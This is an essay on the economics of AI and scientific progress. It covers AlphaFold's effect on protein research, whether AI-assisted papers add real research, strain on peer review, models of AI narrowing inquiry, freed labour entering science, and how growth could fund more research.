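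AlphaFold seems to have caused the shift. By 2024, papers on unsolved proteins were about 50% more likely to cite it than papers on solved ones. Hill and Stein also used the fact that DeepMind made no predictions for chains of fewer than 15 amino acids. Among very short unsolved proteins, research grew far more on those just long enough to get a prediction. The sample is so small that the estimated increase for 2024 could be anything from 2 to 200 times, so this comparison supports the direction of the effect but is almost no help in estimating its size.

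If every field had a tool that raised its research output by 10% without extra scientists, technology would end up about two years ahead. The time that scientists say AI assistants save them would put it about four years ahead. So even on the generous reading, AlphaFold, the most celebrated specialised model, has so far done less for its own field than assistants might be doing for science as a whole. However, the assistant figure is based on scientists' own estimates, while the 10% figure is based on published papers.

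Some of the benefit also depends on laboratories reorganising. Cavalli's *Responding to Advances in AI* studies the academic groups that competed against the first AlphaFold in 2018. Its main finding, as summarised by Hill and Stein, is that groups led by life-science specialists responded by hiring more computer scientists. Yu's *The Impacts of AI at Scale* (2026) finds that the lead authors of papers on protein structures became more experienced on average after AI arrived. Newcomers may therefore be getting fewer chances to lead, a drawback that counts of papers would not show.

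### Why drug research has not followed

The second row of the table covers an early step in finding a drug, testing whether small molecules bind to a protein. Hill and Stein found no sign that researchers had turned to proteins with newly predicted structures, even though a known structure should help chemists simulate which molecules fit before making any. Their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gain as large as the one for papers, and drug companies keep many of their tests secret. Still, a rush towards the new targets would probably have been visible.

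A plausible explanation is that a protein's shape is of little use to a drug company until somebody knows what the protein does. In the 1980s, researchers showed that HIV can't reproduce without an enzyme called a protease. That discovery gave structural biologists a reason to solve the enzyme's shape, which they first did in 1989, and chemists then designed molecules to block it. Regulators approved the first such drug in 1995, unusually fast because they had sped up their reviews during the AIDS epidemic. For most of AlphaFold's new structures, researchers don't yet know what the protein does. Research on how these proteins relate to disease has been growing since about 2023, so drug research may still follow. A shortage of promising proteins is an unlikely explanation, because by one estimate that Hill and Stein cite, drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs target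 only about 15% of those.

Hassabis's conditions help to explain the difference between the two fields. To predict protein shapes, AlphaFold trained on structures deposited publicly over decades, and anyone could check a prediction against an experimental structure. Binding data are plentiful, with more than 24 million results in the public database ChEMBL, but they are spread very unevenly across proteins. Researchers have run 963 sets of tests on one protein that many antidepressants target, while about 99% of the proteins in Hill and Stein's sample have no results from 2017 to 2024. Binding is also only a stand-in for the goal, a drug that is safe and works in patients, which usually takes many years to test. In the search model, AlphaFold improved one input to the ranking but left the later tests as slow and expensive as before.

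### The invention of a method of invention

AlphaFold was built for one problem, but researchers can apply the same kind of machine learning to others. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches described hybrid corn as the invention of a method of inventing, because breeders could reuse the technique to create varieties for different regions. Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern later applied the idea to AI, and Agrawal and colleagues adopt it too. A method like this could matter far more than any single discovery. Whether it permanently raises the growth rate of technology depends on β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

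Agrawal and colleagues (2026) assume that the flow of new ideas is proportional to the stock of existing ones, which means β = 0 and λ = 1 in the equation used here. A single improvement in search then brings a growth gain. If research becomes twice as productive, technology grows twice as fast for ever. They make this assumption partly to keep the mathematics simple, and they acknowledge the contrary evidence from Bloom and colleagues. If β is 2.4, the same improvement brings only a level gain.

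Even then, a method of invention could keep growth high as long as it kept producing useful models. Suppose each new model speeds up, by a factor of fifty, a stage that takes a tenth of all research time. The first raises research effort by 11%, and three of them, each for a different stage, raise it by 42%. If they arrive over nine years, effort grows by nearly 4 percentage points a year more than usual, roughly doubling its normal growth rate. If no other stages suit the method, growth then falls back, and technology ends up about 11% higher than it would have been. The length of the boom depends on how many problems meet Hassabis's conditions. Codreanu and colleagues' inventory of specialised models shows that scientists are trying many of them, but the number of models is little guide to how many change a field as much as AlphaFold did.

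A model could also prolong the boom by continuing to improve, but Carlos Outeiral (2026), in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, calls progress since AlphaFold2 marginal. Outeiral doubts that limited data is the main cause, although new structural data arrive slowly and many of the proteins are near-duplicates of known ones. Outeiral doesn't blame a lack of computing power either, since training AlphaFold2 would cost only about $80,000 at 2026 prices.

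If data turn out to matter, Mohnen and Gans's result becomes more worrying, because laboratories are adding fewer structures from the regions where later models would have the least data. A laboratory that solves an isolated protein bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to whoever trains the next model. Agrawal and colleagues' search model allows for the same trade-off, since testing an unlikely candidate can be worthwhile because the result improves later predictions. Governments have paid for such work before. Between 2000 and 2017, the US Protein Structure Initiative chose proteins from families with no known structure and spent roughly $66,000 to $138,000 on each one it solved. At those prices, a thousand such structures would cost $66 million to $138 million.

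## Does more scientific output mean more scientific progress?

Scientists who use AI publish more papers than those who don't. It is harder to tell whether science advances faster as a result, because a paper can be trivial, mistaken or unread. Research effort (S) rises only to the extent that the extra papers contain extra research.

### The argument that AI could slow science

The best-known argument that more scientific output may not mean more progress is *Could AI slow science?*, published in July 2025 by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University. The yearly number of papers grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, and the seven largest funding countries quadrupled their research spending between 2000 and 2021, but progress held steady or slowed by the measures Narayanan and Kapoor collect. They call this the production-progress paradox. They conclude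 that something other than a lack of papers is holding science back, and they compare speeding up production to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the jam.

They suspect that researchers' limited attention is holding back progress. Someone who reads 200 papers a year in a field that publishes 10,000 sees 2% of them, and only 1% if the field doubles its output. They cite Chu and Evans, who found that citations in very large fields concentrate on papers that are already famous, which makes it hard for new ideas to get noticed. Universities make this worse by hiring and promoting people for the number of papers they write, which rewards safe projects. If they are right, AI would increase the number of papers but not the number of people available to read them.

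The paradox is weaker evidence than it looks, because if ideas get harder to find, the idea production function predicts steady progress from growing research effort even when scientists publish in the best possible way. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that explanation because new tools and new fields keep supplying easy problems. But Bloom and colleagues' estimates already include the help researchers got from better tools, and research productivity still fell.

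Two of the essay's other measures rely on Nobel Prizes. Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare prize-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s, and the scientists rated early and late ones about equally important. Matt Clancy found that the share of prize-winning work published in the 20 years before the award fell from 90% in 1970 to 50% in 2015. However, the committees award roughly the same number of prizes each year, so the survey can't show whether great discoveries have become more common. If they had, deserving work would wait longer for a prize, which could explain the fall in Clancy's figure.

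The claim that too many papers slow progress needs a strong assumption. In the equation, more research effort reduces progress only if λ is negative, and even the sceptical result from Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho is that λ may be close to zero. It is more plausible that AI raises the number of papers much faster than it raises S, and that everyone loses some time sorting through them. Even then, a scientist who saves 7 hours a week with AI and loses 2 to other people's AI-assisted papers still gains 5 hours. Scientists report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, but that suggests a shortage of laboratory capacity more than of readers.

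Narayanan and Kapoor also raise concerns that don't depend on overproduction, the best documented of which is error. Their review found mistakes in the use of machine learning in more than 600 papers across 30 fields. Such mistakes can persist for years because peer reviewers rarely look at code and often can't get access to it. When researchers promised to share the data and code for 1,800 biomedical papers, they failed to do so for 93% of them. A separate review of more than 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI found no clinically useful tools. Most of this evidence is about older machine learning used carelessly, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI can also find errors.

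Good predictions could also keep scientists using a bad theory. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' movements well by adding small circles, called epicycles, to their paths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the Sun-centred model was about equally accurate and won because it was simpler. Copernicus's version was about as accurate as the Earth-centred model, but Kepler's later version, with elliptical orbits, predicted the planets' positions much better, which helped the Sun-centred model win. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also gives a more recent example, an AI model that Vafa and colleagues trained on 10 million planetary orbits. It predicted orbits very well without learning the law of gravity behind them.

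The last concern is human understanding. The mathematician William Thurston proved so many of the main theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, that other mathematicians left the field, although plenty of interesting questions remained. AI could drive researchers out of other fields in the same way if it solves problems without helping people understand the solutions. According to the essay, this matters most in pure mathematics and less in areas such as weather forecasting, where the answer is useful in itself.

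A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected more broadly that the essay opens with company leaders' forecasts about future AI, but its argument is about systems much like the language models of July 2025. The argument could be correct for AI assistants but of little use for predicting the effects of AI that does whole research projects. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a slowdown isn't inevitable, and they expect scientific institutions to adapt in the long run.

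### Do scientists who use AI study fewer topics?

Messeri and Crockett warned in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that AI could produce scientific monocultures, in which a few methods and questions crowd out the rest. Hao, Xu and colleagues ran the largest test so far in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (2026). They trained a language model to recognise from a paper's title and abstract whether it used AI, and applied it to 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The model identified 310,957 papers that used AI, or 0.75%. Most of these used older machine learning rather than chatbots.

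Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and led their first project 1.37 years earlier. Their teams were 19% smaller, mainly because they included fewer junior scientists.

To measure the range of topics, the team turned each paper's title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where similar papers lie close together. They drew batches of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its farthest paper. The typical distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers than for other papers, and AI papers covered a narrower range in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many researchers were building on the same popular result but not on each other's work.

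These findings do not show that AI triples a scientist's output, because prolific scientists have more chances to write a paper that uses AI and so be counted as users. If each paper had a 1% chance of using AI, 26% of scientists with 30 papers would count as users, but only 3% of those with three. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage persisted when they compared people with similar early careers, which removes some of this bias, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish that AI caused it.

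The 4.63% narrowing is a difference between AI papers and other papers, so it doesn't mean that science as a whole covers a narrower range of topics than it used to. If the AI papers were written in addition to everything else, no topic would have disappeared. Some of the gap may also come from vocabulary, since papers that share a method use some of the same words. The later work citing a given AI paper was 3.46% broader than the work citing other papers.

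AI would narrow science only if it drew people away from other questions. That is plausible, because the team found that AI use was concentrated where data were plentiful, while a topic's popularity and funding priority made almost no difference. But AI can also broaden research. AlphaFold supplied structures for neglected proteins, and Hill and Stein found that biologists then shifted towards studying those proteins. An AI tool may well narrow research when it needs existing data and broaden it when it supplies new data.

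### More papers in smoother prose

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied AI as a writing aid. They collected 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. To learn how AI-written text differs from human writing, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared how often each word appeared in the originals and the rewrites. They counted a scientist as an AI adopter from the first paper whose abstract looked AI-assisted, then compared the change in that scientist's output with the change for similar scientists who hadn't adopted AI.

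Output rose by 36% on arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), 53% on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% on SSRN (social science). The gains were largest for scientists with Asian names at Asian institutions, at between 43% and 89%, compared with 24% to 46% for scientists with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. This suggests that much of the benefit came from making it easier to write in a second language.

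Following the same people over time is a better test than comparing users with non-users, but it isn't an experiment. The study dates adoption from a submitted paper, so a busy spell could produce both the apparent adoption and the rise in output. The team says the study does not identify cause. AI-assisted writing was also spreading quickly. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimated that by September 2024 language models had modified up to 22% of computer science papers and up to 9% of papers in mathematics and in the Nature family of journals.

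If 36% more papers meant 36% more research, technology would end up about 10% higher in the long run at the usual exponents. But scientists in 2026, with far better models, say they save 7 hours a week, which implies only about 16% more research. The extra papers therefore probably contain less research each, or report finished work that would otherwise have gone unpublished, which is a useful but one-time gain.

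The study's most worrying result is about the quality of AI-assisted papers, which were less likely to be published the more complex their prose was. Before AI, by contrast, papers with longer words and sentences were somewhat more likely to get through peer review, perhaps because careful authors wrote that way. Reviewers' scores for the 7,243 papers submitted in 2024 to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, showed the same reversal.

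Elaborate prose has become a bad sign in AI-assisted papers, but this doesn't mean that those papers are worse on average. The detection method also misses authors who edit AI text heavily, so the ones it catches may be the careless ones. Still, editors have lost a quick but crude way to judge a manuscript. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that editors will rely more on an author's reputation and university, which would hurt the people AI helped to write in English.

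Kusumegi and colleagues found more encouraging evidence about the range of science. After Microsoft added an AI chatbot to Bing in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened books 26% more often, relative to people who came through Google. They also opened newer and less-cited papers. This is the study's best causal evidence, because the launch date had nothing to do with any scientist's productivity, although the chatbot may have drawn a different kind of user to Bing. AI-assisted authors also cited slightly newer and less famous work than before. These results don't contradict those of Hao and colleagues, who measured which topics people study rather than what they read.

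### Who checks the papers?

Before a journal or conference accepts a paper, other experts review it, usually unpaid. In *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, Verma (2026) notes that much of this work falls to graduate students and other early-career researchers. The best figures come from three AI conferences. Verma gives those for AAAI, and the rest are from the organisers' own reports, NeurIPS (2025) and ICLR (2026).

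| Conference | Submissions | Earlier submissions | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI 2026 | nearly 29,000 | about half as many in 2025 | 28,000, counting the whole programme committee |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 9,467 in 2020 | 21,921 |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 7,243 in 2024 | 18,054 |

AAAI, NeurIPS and ICLR each found roughly one reviewer per submission. AAAI tripled its committee in one year to do this, which must have brought in many people with little experience. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes how hard it was to recruit enough reviewers and to apply one standard to so many papers. ICLR's reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, about four each. If each review took five hours, that is about 190 years of full-time work.

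AI-written papers explain only part of this growth, because research on AI is booming and submissions to these conferences would have risen anyway. But journals in other fields are struggling too. *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) describes a journal that rejected a bioinformatics paper unread because it had more submissions than it could review. Turner had reviewed 13 manuscripts for a single journal in six months and was declining more requests than ever. *The Pressure Point* (Hansen, 2026) reports that the publishers APS and Sage discussed the same problem in autumn 2026 with Silverchair, a company that runs submission systems.

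Even with enough reviewers, more weak submissions would lower the share of published papers that are good. Suppose 250 of 1,000 submissions are good, and reviewers accept 80% of the good ones and 20% of the rest. They accept 200 good papers and 150 weak ones, so 57% of what they publish is good. If AI adds 1,000 weak submissions and the reviewers are just as accurate, they accept 200 good papers and 350 weak ones, and the good share drops to 36%. To get back to 57%, they would have to accept under 9% of weak papers instead of 20%.

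Preprint servers have no peer review to screen papers. In October 2026 arXiv limited each author to two submissions a month. Cutts (2026), in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*, welcomes the cap and argues that science would be better off with fewer papers. A cap makes it harder to build a career on volume, but it applies regardless of a paper's quality.

### Can AI do the reviewing?

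AI could check every submission within minutes. It already seems useful for criticizing drafts, as Google's tool does for conference papers, and authors can check each criticism and ignore any that are wrong. Using AI to help decide what gets published is harder, because some authors will try to deceive it. Ananya (2026), in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, reports that this is easy.

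Even honest authors could undermine an AI gatekeeper if they can run the same model themselves, because they can revise until the paper passes. Passing would then show little except that they had done this. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Goodhart's law, the general rule that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. AI is safer to use for narrow tasks with a checkable answer, such as rerunning the code or looking for a statistical mistake. Human reviewers mostly skip these tasks, so AI would be adding checks to the process. There is no such test for whether a result matters or whether anyone should spend years following it up.

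### Two models in which AI makes research less inventive

Two theoretical papers from 2026 work out how AI could reduce innovation even if everyone used it competently. Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, divide innovation into two stages. AI first condenses existing knowledge, and people then combine what remains into new ideas. With too little material, people have nothing to combine, and with too much they can't take it in, so a researcher is most productive somewhere in between. The model assumes that

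refined knowledge = stock of knowledge / level of AI technology

so better AI always passes on less. In a middle range, researchers could have used more material than they receive. Faster AI progress then reduces the supply further, and each researcher discovers less. The paper calls this the AI trap. Its example of what gets lost is a groove pattern that engineers developed for space shuttle runways and that later made highways safer in the rain. A specialised AI tool for road builders might have discarded it as irrelevant.

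The trap lowers research productivity but doesn't lower long-run growth. On the model's steady path, refined knowledge stays constant, so the stock of knowledge must grow as fast as AI improves, and faster AI progress means faster growth. Society makes up for less productive researchers by employing more of them. If AI progress speeds up by 10% and each researcher becomes 2% less productive, the share of people in research has to rise by about 12%.

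The model's conclusions all depend on the assumption that AI refines knowledge by discarding some of it. Kusumegi and colleagues found that AI search led people to more books and more obscure papers, which suggests the opposite. The model also assumes that only humans do the creative stage, so we can learn little from it about AI that has its own ideas.

The result in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) comes from competition between firms. A firm can combine closely related ideas or distant ones, which succeed less often but bring larger gains. A successful firm has a monopoly until a rival's innovation replaces it. AI takes over a growing share of research tasks and helps most with distant combinations, so firms at first try more of them.

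But AI helps rivals too. If a firm discounts future profits at 5% a year and has a 10% annual risk of being overtaken, its monopoly is worth 1/(0.05 + 0.10) = 6.7 years of profit. At a 40% risk, it is worth 2.2 years. The higher risk reduces the reward for near and distant combinations in the same proportion, so it wouldn't by itself make firms favour near ones. In the model, however, a distant combination also opens up more opportunities for others, which brings forward its own replacement. If this raises the risk by half, the monopoly loses 25% of its value when the initial risk is 10%, and 31% when it is 40%. Faster innovation therefore increases the share of the monopoly's value that a firm loses by choosing a distant combination.

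With the paper's standard settings, firms combine the most distant ideas when AI does about 80% of research tasks. Beyond that, they combine closer ideas, but growth keeps rising because innovations come more often. If distant ideas create even more openings for rivals, the distance between combined ideas peaks at about 25% automation, and growth peaks at about 70% before falling. The team chose these settings to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from data. If distant ideas create no more openings than close ones, more automation never leads firms to combine closer ideas. The mechanism applies to firms that profit from temporary monopolies, and much less to universities.

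Other assumptions can reverse the order. In two models by the economist Joshua Gans, which Bazzichi and colleagues review, moderately capable AI favours incremental research because it makes work in familiar areas easier, and only highly capable AI pushes scientists towards novelty. Bazzichi and colleagues suggest testing such predictions by using the text and citations of papers and patents to measure how far apart the ideas they combine are, then tracking how that distance changes as researchers use more AI.

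## Could AI free more people to do science?

AI could also increase the number of scientists. If AI takes over part of the work in offices, shops and software companies, employers need fewer people for the same output. Some of the workers they no longer need could train as researchers, and research effort (S) rises once somebody hires them. The bottleneck in this process limits how much S can rise, and it is probably not the first step, freeing people from other jobs.

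### How many people do research now?

The world had 1,486 researchers per million people in 2023, up from 1,141 in 2015, according to *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* from the UN Statistics Division. That makes about 12 million researchers, counted in full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on research count as one. Europe and Northern America had 4,358 per million, and sub-Saharan Africa had 88. If the whole world matched Europe and Northern America, there would be nearly three times as many researchers as now.

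Researchers made up 1.1% of employment in the average OECD country in 2024, up from 0.8% in 2015 (OECD, 2026). The OECD is a group of mostly rich countries, and its figures include engineers and managers who run research projects in companies. Software developers and other computing professionals made up 3.1% of employment. If AI freed a third of them and they all went into research, the number of researchers would almost double. Tripling the number of researchers worldwide would take another 24 million people, or 0.3% of the population.

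The history of farming suggests that when technology frees workers, few of them end up in research. Around 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do today. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates that researchers made up 0.6% of the US labour force in 1960 and 1.4% in 2017. Farming's share fell by about 38 percentage points, while research's share rose by at most 1.4. Most of the labour went into factories, offices and services. Ekerdt and Wu link the growth in research largely to the spread of college education, so freeing people from farm work was not enough by itself.

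### What would three times as many researchers achieve?

If the newcomers were as able as existing researchers, tripling their number would make technology 1.41 times as high in the long run as it would otherwise be (3^(0.75/2.4) = 3^0.3125 = 1.41). That is about 27 years of progress at the old pace. The table assumes that the tripling takes 20 years and comes on top of the usual 4% annual growth in research effort, so effort grows by nearly 10% a year during that period.

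| Years from the start | Growth of technology per year | Technology compared with the old path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25% | the same |
| 10 | 1.77% | 3% higher |
| 20 | 2.23% | 11% higher |
| 40 | 1.65% | 26% higher |
| 60 | 1.44% | 33% higher |
| Long run | 1.25% | 41% higher |

Expanding the research workforce raises the level of technology but can't permanently raise its growth rate, because the number of researchers can outgrow the population only while their share of it rises. Growth peaks when the expansion ends and then falls back. Even if one in five workers in OECD countries did research, and all of them were as good as today's researchers, technology would end up only about 2.5 times as high as it otherwise would.

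Most of the growth in research effort already comes from a rising share of people working in research. The number of researchers worldwide has grown by 4.4% a year since 2015, and population growth accounts for only about one percentage point of that. If the share stopped rising, research effort would grow by 1% a year, which would support technology growth of just 0.3%. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) cites a similar result from Charles Jones, that population growth explains 0.3 percentage points of the 2% average annual growth of the past 75 years. The rest came from better education, more efficient use of resources and a larger share of effort going into research, none of which can continue indefinitely. Labour freed by AI could therefore be valuable even if growth never accelerated, because it could delay a slowdown.

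### How long does it take to make a scientist?

In 2009 another economist, Benjamin Jones, described a "burden of knowledge". As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People respond by studying longer, specialising more narrowly and working in teams that combine their specialities. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) argues that this burden drove science's long shift from the lone genius to the large team.

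Long training takes up a larger share of the working years left to people who change careers. Someone who qualifies at 30 and retires at 65 can do research for 35 years. An accountant who loses a job at 40 and trains for six years can do it for 19, so it takes nearly two such recruits to supply as many years of research as one person who qualifies at 30. Existing scientists also have to spend some of their research time teaching the newcomers, so a rapid expansion could lower S at first.

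Universities would need far more places too. The United States awarded 45,000 science and engineering doctorates in 2023 and China 53,000 in 2022, more than any other countries, according to NCSES, the US government's statistical agency for science. At those rates, the two countries together would need about 245 years to train 24 million people. This overstates the problem, since many researchers in companies have no doctorate.

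The quality of the training also matters. *Will The University Endowment Tax Slow Scientific Progress?* uses the rankings that MIT's admissions committee gave applicants to its economics doctorate, which strongly predict later success. Among comparable applicants, those who graduated from one of the top eight US schools later produced 60% to 75% more publications, weighted by impact, than those who graduated elsewhere. Economics may be unusual, but if the gap reflects teaching and contacts that are hard to copy, students in hastily created programmes would achieve less than equally talented students do now.

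AI might shorten the training. Bianchini and Coroama use Agrawal and colleagues' term "task opening" for cases where AI lets people do work that used to require a specialist, such as data analysis in the social sciences. The opposite, "task closing", happens when AI is most useful to people with deep expertise, as in theoretical physics. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) finds that scientists have worked across a wider range of fields since 2022, and suggests that AI may have made it easier to enter a new one. These people were already scientists, though, so the finding is weak evidence about what a retrained accountant could do.

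### Would the newcomers be as good?

If the people with the most talent for research already do it, expanding the research workforce means drawing on people with less talent. Ekerdt and Wu find that people who leave research for other graduate jobs earn less than the researchers who stay, which suggests that the researchers most likely to leave are less able than average. Using a model fitted to this and other earnings data, they estimate that the average ability of US researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017.

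The share of the labour force in research rose 2.3-fold over the period, from 0.6% to 1.4%. But researchers' average ability fell to 51% of its old level, so effective research per member of the labour force rose by only 19% (2.33 × 0.51 = 1.19). If the share now tripled and the same pattern held, research effort would rise by about 25% instead of 200%.

Their correction goes with a higher ratio of λ to β, about 0.6. At that ratio, a 25% rise in effort would raise technology by 14% in the long run, about a third of the 41% gain from equally able researchers. The estimate is sensitive to the inputs. Ekerdt and Wu also describe the increase in the share as threefold, which would make the gain 29%.

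Patent data suggest the same. In a July 2026 appendix, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) compare US inventors by the decade of their first patent. Those who started in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations in their early careers than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of each patent. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that the burden of knowledge could explain part of this gap, because inventors may now need longer to become productive. The paper's main estimate depends on earnings, which are a doubtful measure of scientific talent, particularly in universities.

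The next expansion might also draw on different people. The fall in ability that Ekerdt and Wu estimate comes mainly from the growth of college education, which brought in people who would not previously have gone to college. AI might instead free graduates who could have been good scientists but chose better-paid work. Many other able people never had the chance to do research. Women make up only 31.4% of the world's researchers, and if as many women as men did research, the total would rise by 37% with no obvious reason for average ability to fall. The same is true of recruiting more researchers from most of sub-Saharan Africa, which is more likely to lack universities and laboratories than talent.

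An expansion of the scientific workforce would probably look less successful in its first years than it would later. *Publish or Perish* (2023), a study of 5.6 million biomedical articles, finds that abler authors have longer publishing careers, so young researchers are less able on average than older ones. But it also finds that the quality of a given researcher's work declines with age. A younger workforce might therefore improve as the weaker recruits leave, and benefit from having more people in their most creative years.

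### Who would hire them?

Public employers were not expanding in 2025. Among the nine countries that had reported by March 2026, government research budgets fell by more than 5% after inflation, and the US budget fell by 7.9% (OECD, 2026). The United States also lost 20,000 scientific research jobs in 2025 (Gresser, 2026). Budget cuts are a more obvious cause of those losses than AI. Anyone who lost other work to AI that year and looked for a research post would have been competing with experienced scientists who had just lost theirs.

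AI could free more people to do science but also make governments less willing to pay them to do it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) warns that if academics show that AI can do a large share of their work, policymakers may cut research budgets, which have less political protection than health or defence budgets. Separately, a richer economy might pay for more research posts.

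Timing is another difficulty, because this channel works best if AI becomes good at other jobs well before it becomes good at research. AI's recent progress in mathematics and coding makes that order look unlikely, and AI that can do most of a programmer's or accountant's work can probably do much of a scientist's desk work too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the total amount of thinking AI does is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. A laboratory with money to spend could then choose between a recruit who needs six years of training and AI it can use at once, so it would mostly want people for work that AI can't do, such as handling samples and equipment.

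### Time freed inside science

It would be quicker to free existing researchers from work that isn't research, such as applying for money. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) uses a model of how researchers divide their time to estimate that they would do about 25% more research in total if they had more guaranteed funding and so spent less time raising money. At the usual exponents, this would leave technology about 7% higher in the long run, without training any new researchers. In that scenario, though, total research budgets also grow by roughly 40%.

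AI could save this time more cheaply by helping to write the applications, but competition can cancel the benefit. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) describes an analysis that found applications to 12 funders rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025. If the number of grants stays the same, each application is 36% less likely to succeed. AI would have to cut the writing time per application by 36% to keep total writing time from rising, and reviewers would still have 57% more applications to read. Tighter budgets may also have pushed more people to apply, so AI may not account for the whole increase.

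AI might also let smaller groups do what large teams do now. Bianchini and Coroama studied 117,211 papers published in the journal PLOS ONE from 2018 to 2025, which list which of 14 jobs each author did, from designing the study to writing software. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, fewer people did each job than expected from the earlier trend, and each person did a narrower range of jobs. The change was concentrated in new teams, while groups that had worked together before mostly kept their habits.

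If three people can do what used to take four, the fourth can start another project, and S rises as if the team had hired someone. But contribution statements would look the same if the fourth person had left science. The study also compares papers from before and after a single date, so it can't separate the effect of AI from other changes after 2022.

### What happens to junior scientists?

The fourth person on the team may well be a junior scientist, since the AI-using teams that Hao and colleagues studied were smaller mainly because they had fewer junior scientists. But those teams may have differed from others even before they used AI. Chen, Qiao and Zhang (2026) find in *Over a Century of Economics Research Collaboration* that the mix of junior and senior authors in economics has stayed stable, although a change in the last three years could easily be missed in a record going back to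 1886.

Some evidence suggests that AI projects need more people. Hosseinioun, Uzzi and Fosse (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, examined biomedical funding proposals and found that AI projects shifted their budgets towards people. If AI were simply replacing staff, one would expect the opposite. However, proposals show planned rather than actual spending, and the money for staff could pay for one expensive AI specialist instead of two doctoral students.

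Companies compete for the same graduates. NCSES reports that between 2014 and 2024, the number of US computer science degrees more than doubled at bachelor's level and more than tripled at master's level, but rose by only 50% at doctoral level. Most of the additional students therefore stopped before doctoral research training, and well-paid industry jobs are a likely reason. If AI weakened the market for programmers, more students might stay on for doctorates. Scientists who move to companies still count towards S if they do research there, although competitors may learn less from their results.

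The damage from losing junior posts would go beyond the immediate fall in numbers. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) compares science to a craft, in which people learn judgement by working beside someone who has it. When AI agents design the experiments and analyse the data, people move from doing the work to supervising it, and students may never get the practice that made their supervisors competent. The full effect would take decades to appear, as older scientists retire. A permanent 20% cut in the number of people entering research would eventually shrink the human research workforce by 20% and leave the level of technology about 7% lower than it would otherwise be, unless AI did the missing work. That would more than cancel the 5% gain from the hours that AI assistants appear to save.

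## Could economic growth from AI pay for more research?

AI could help pay for new researchers' salaries and laboratories by making the economy larger. If a fixed share of output goes to research, research effort (S) rises with output. The resulting ideas then raise output again, which pays for still more research. This feedback loop is weak at the usual exponents, and spending a larger share of income on research would do much more for research than moderate economic growth would.

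### What the world spends now

The OECD estimates that the world spent about $3.8 trillion on research and development (R&D) in 2024, adjusting for price differences between countries. That is roughly 2% of world output. China and the United States each spent about $1 trillion, and the European Union about $0.6 trillion. At market exchange rates, though, China spent half as much as the United States.

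Companies carry out 73% of R&D in OECD countries, up from 67% in 2010. In the United States they fund 75% of it, according to NCSES. Two thirds of American R&D is development, which means turning knowledge into better products and processes. Governments matter more for basic research, but their share of its funding is shrinking. NSF's *New report shows China science enterprise on the rise* puts the federal share of US basic research funding at 41% in 2023, down from 52% in 2012, while the business share rose from 21% to 35%.

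Countries spend very different shares of their income on research. The last column of the table shows how technology would change in the long run if the whole world moved from 2% to each country's share. The calculation uses the usual exponents and assumes that each extra dollar buys as much research as the last.

| Economy | R&D as a share of output, 2024 | Long-run technology if the world spent this share |
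|---|---|---|
| European Union | 2.1% | 2% higher |
| OECD average, and China | 2.7% | 10% higher |
| United States | 3.4% | 18% higher |
| Korea | 5.1% | 34% higher |
| Israel | 6.8% | 47% higher |

The share doesn't rise automatically as economies grow. It has been flat since 2020 in both the OECD and the European Union.

### Faster growth or a larger share?

Suppose AI makes the world economy 13% larger, about what ten years of growth at 3.25% instead of 2% would do. If the research share stays the same, S also rises by 13%. Technology then ends up 1.13^0.3125 = 1.04 times as high as it otherwise would be (0.3125 is λ/β), a lead of about three years. If the economy stays the same size but the research share doubles, technology ends up 1.24 times as high, a lead of 17 years.

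Growth would make the larger share easier to afford. In the first case, the extra output is worth 13% of the old economy, and research costs 2% of the old economy. Spending about 15% of the extra output on research would therefore double the research budget and bring its share of the new economy to 3.5%, close to the share the United States already spends. But governments and companies would have to choose to spend the money this way.

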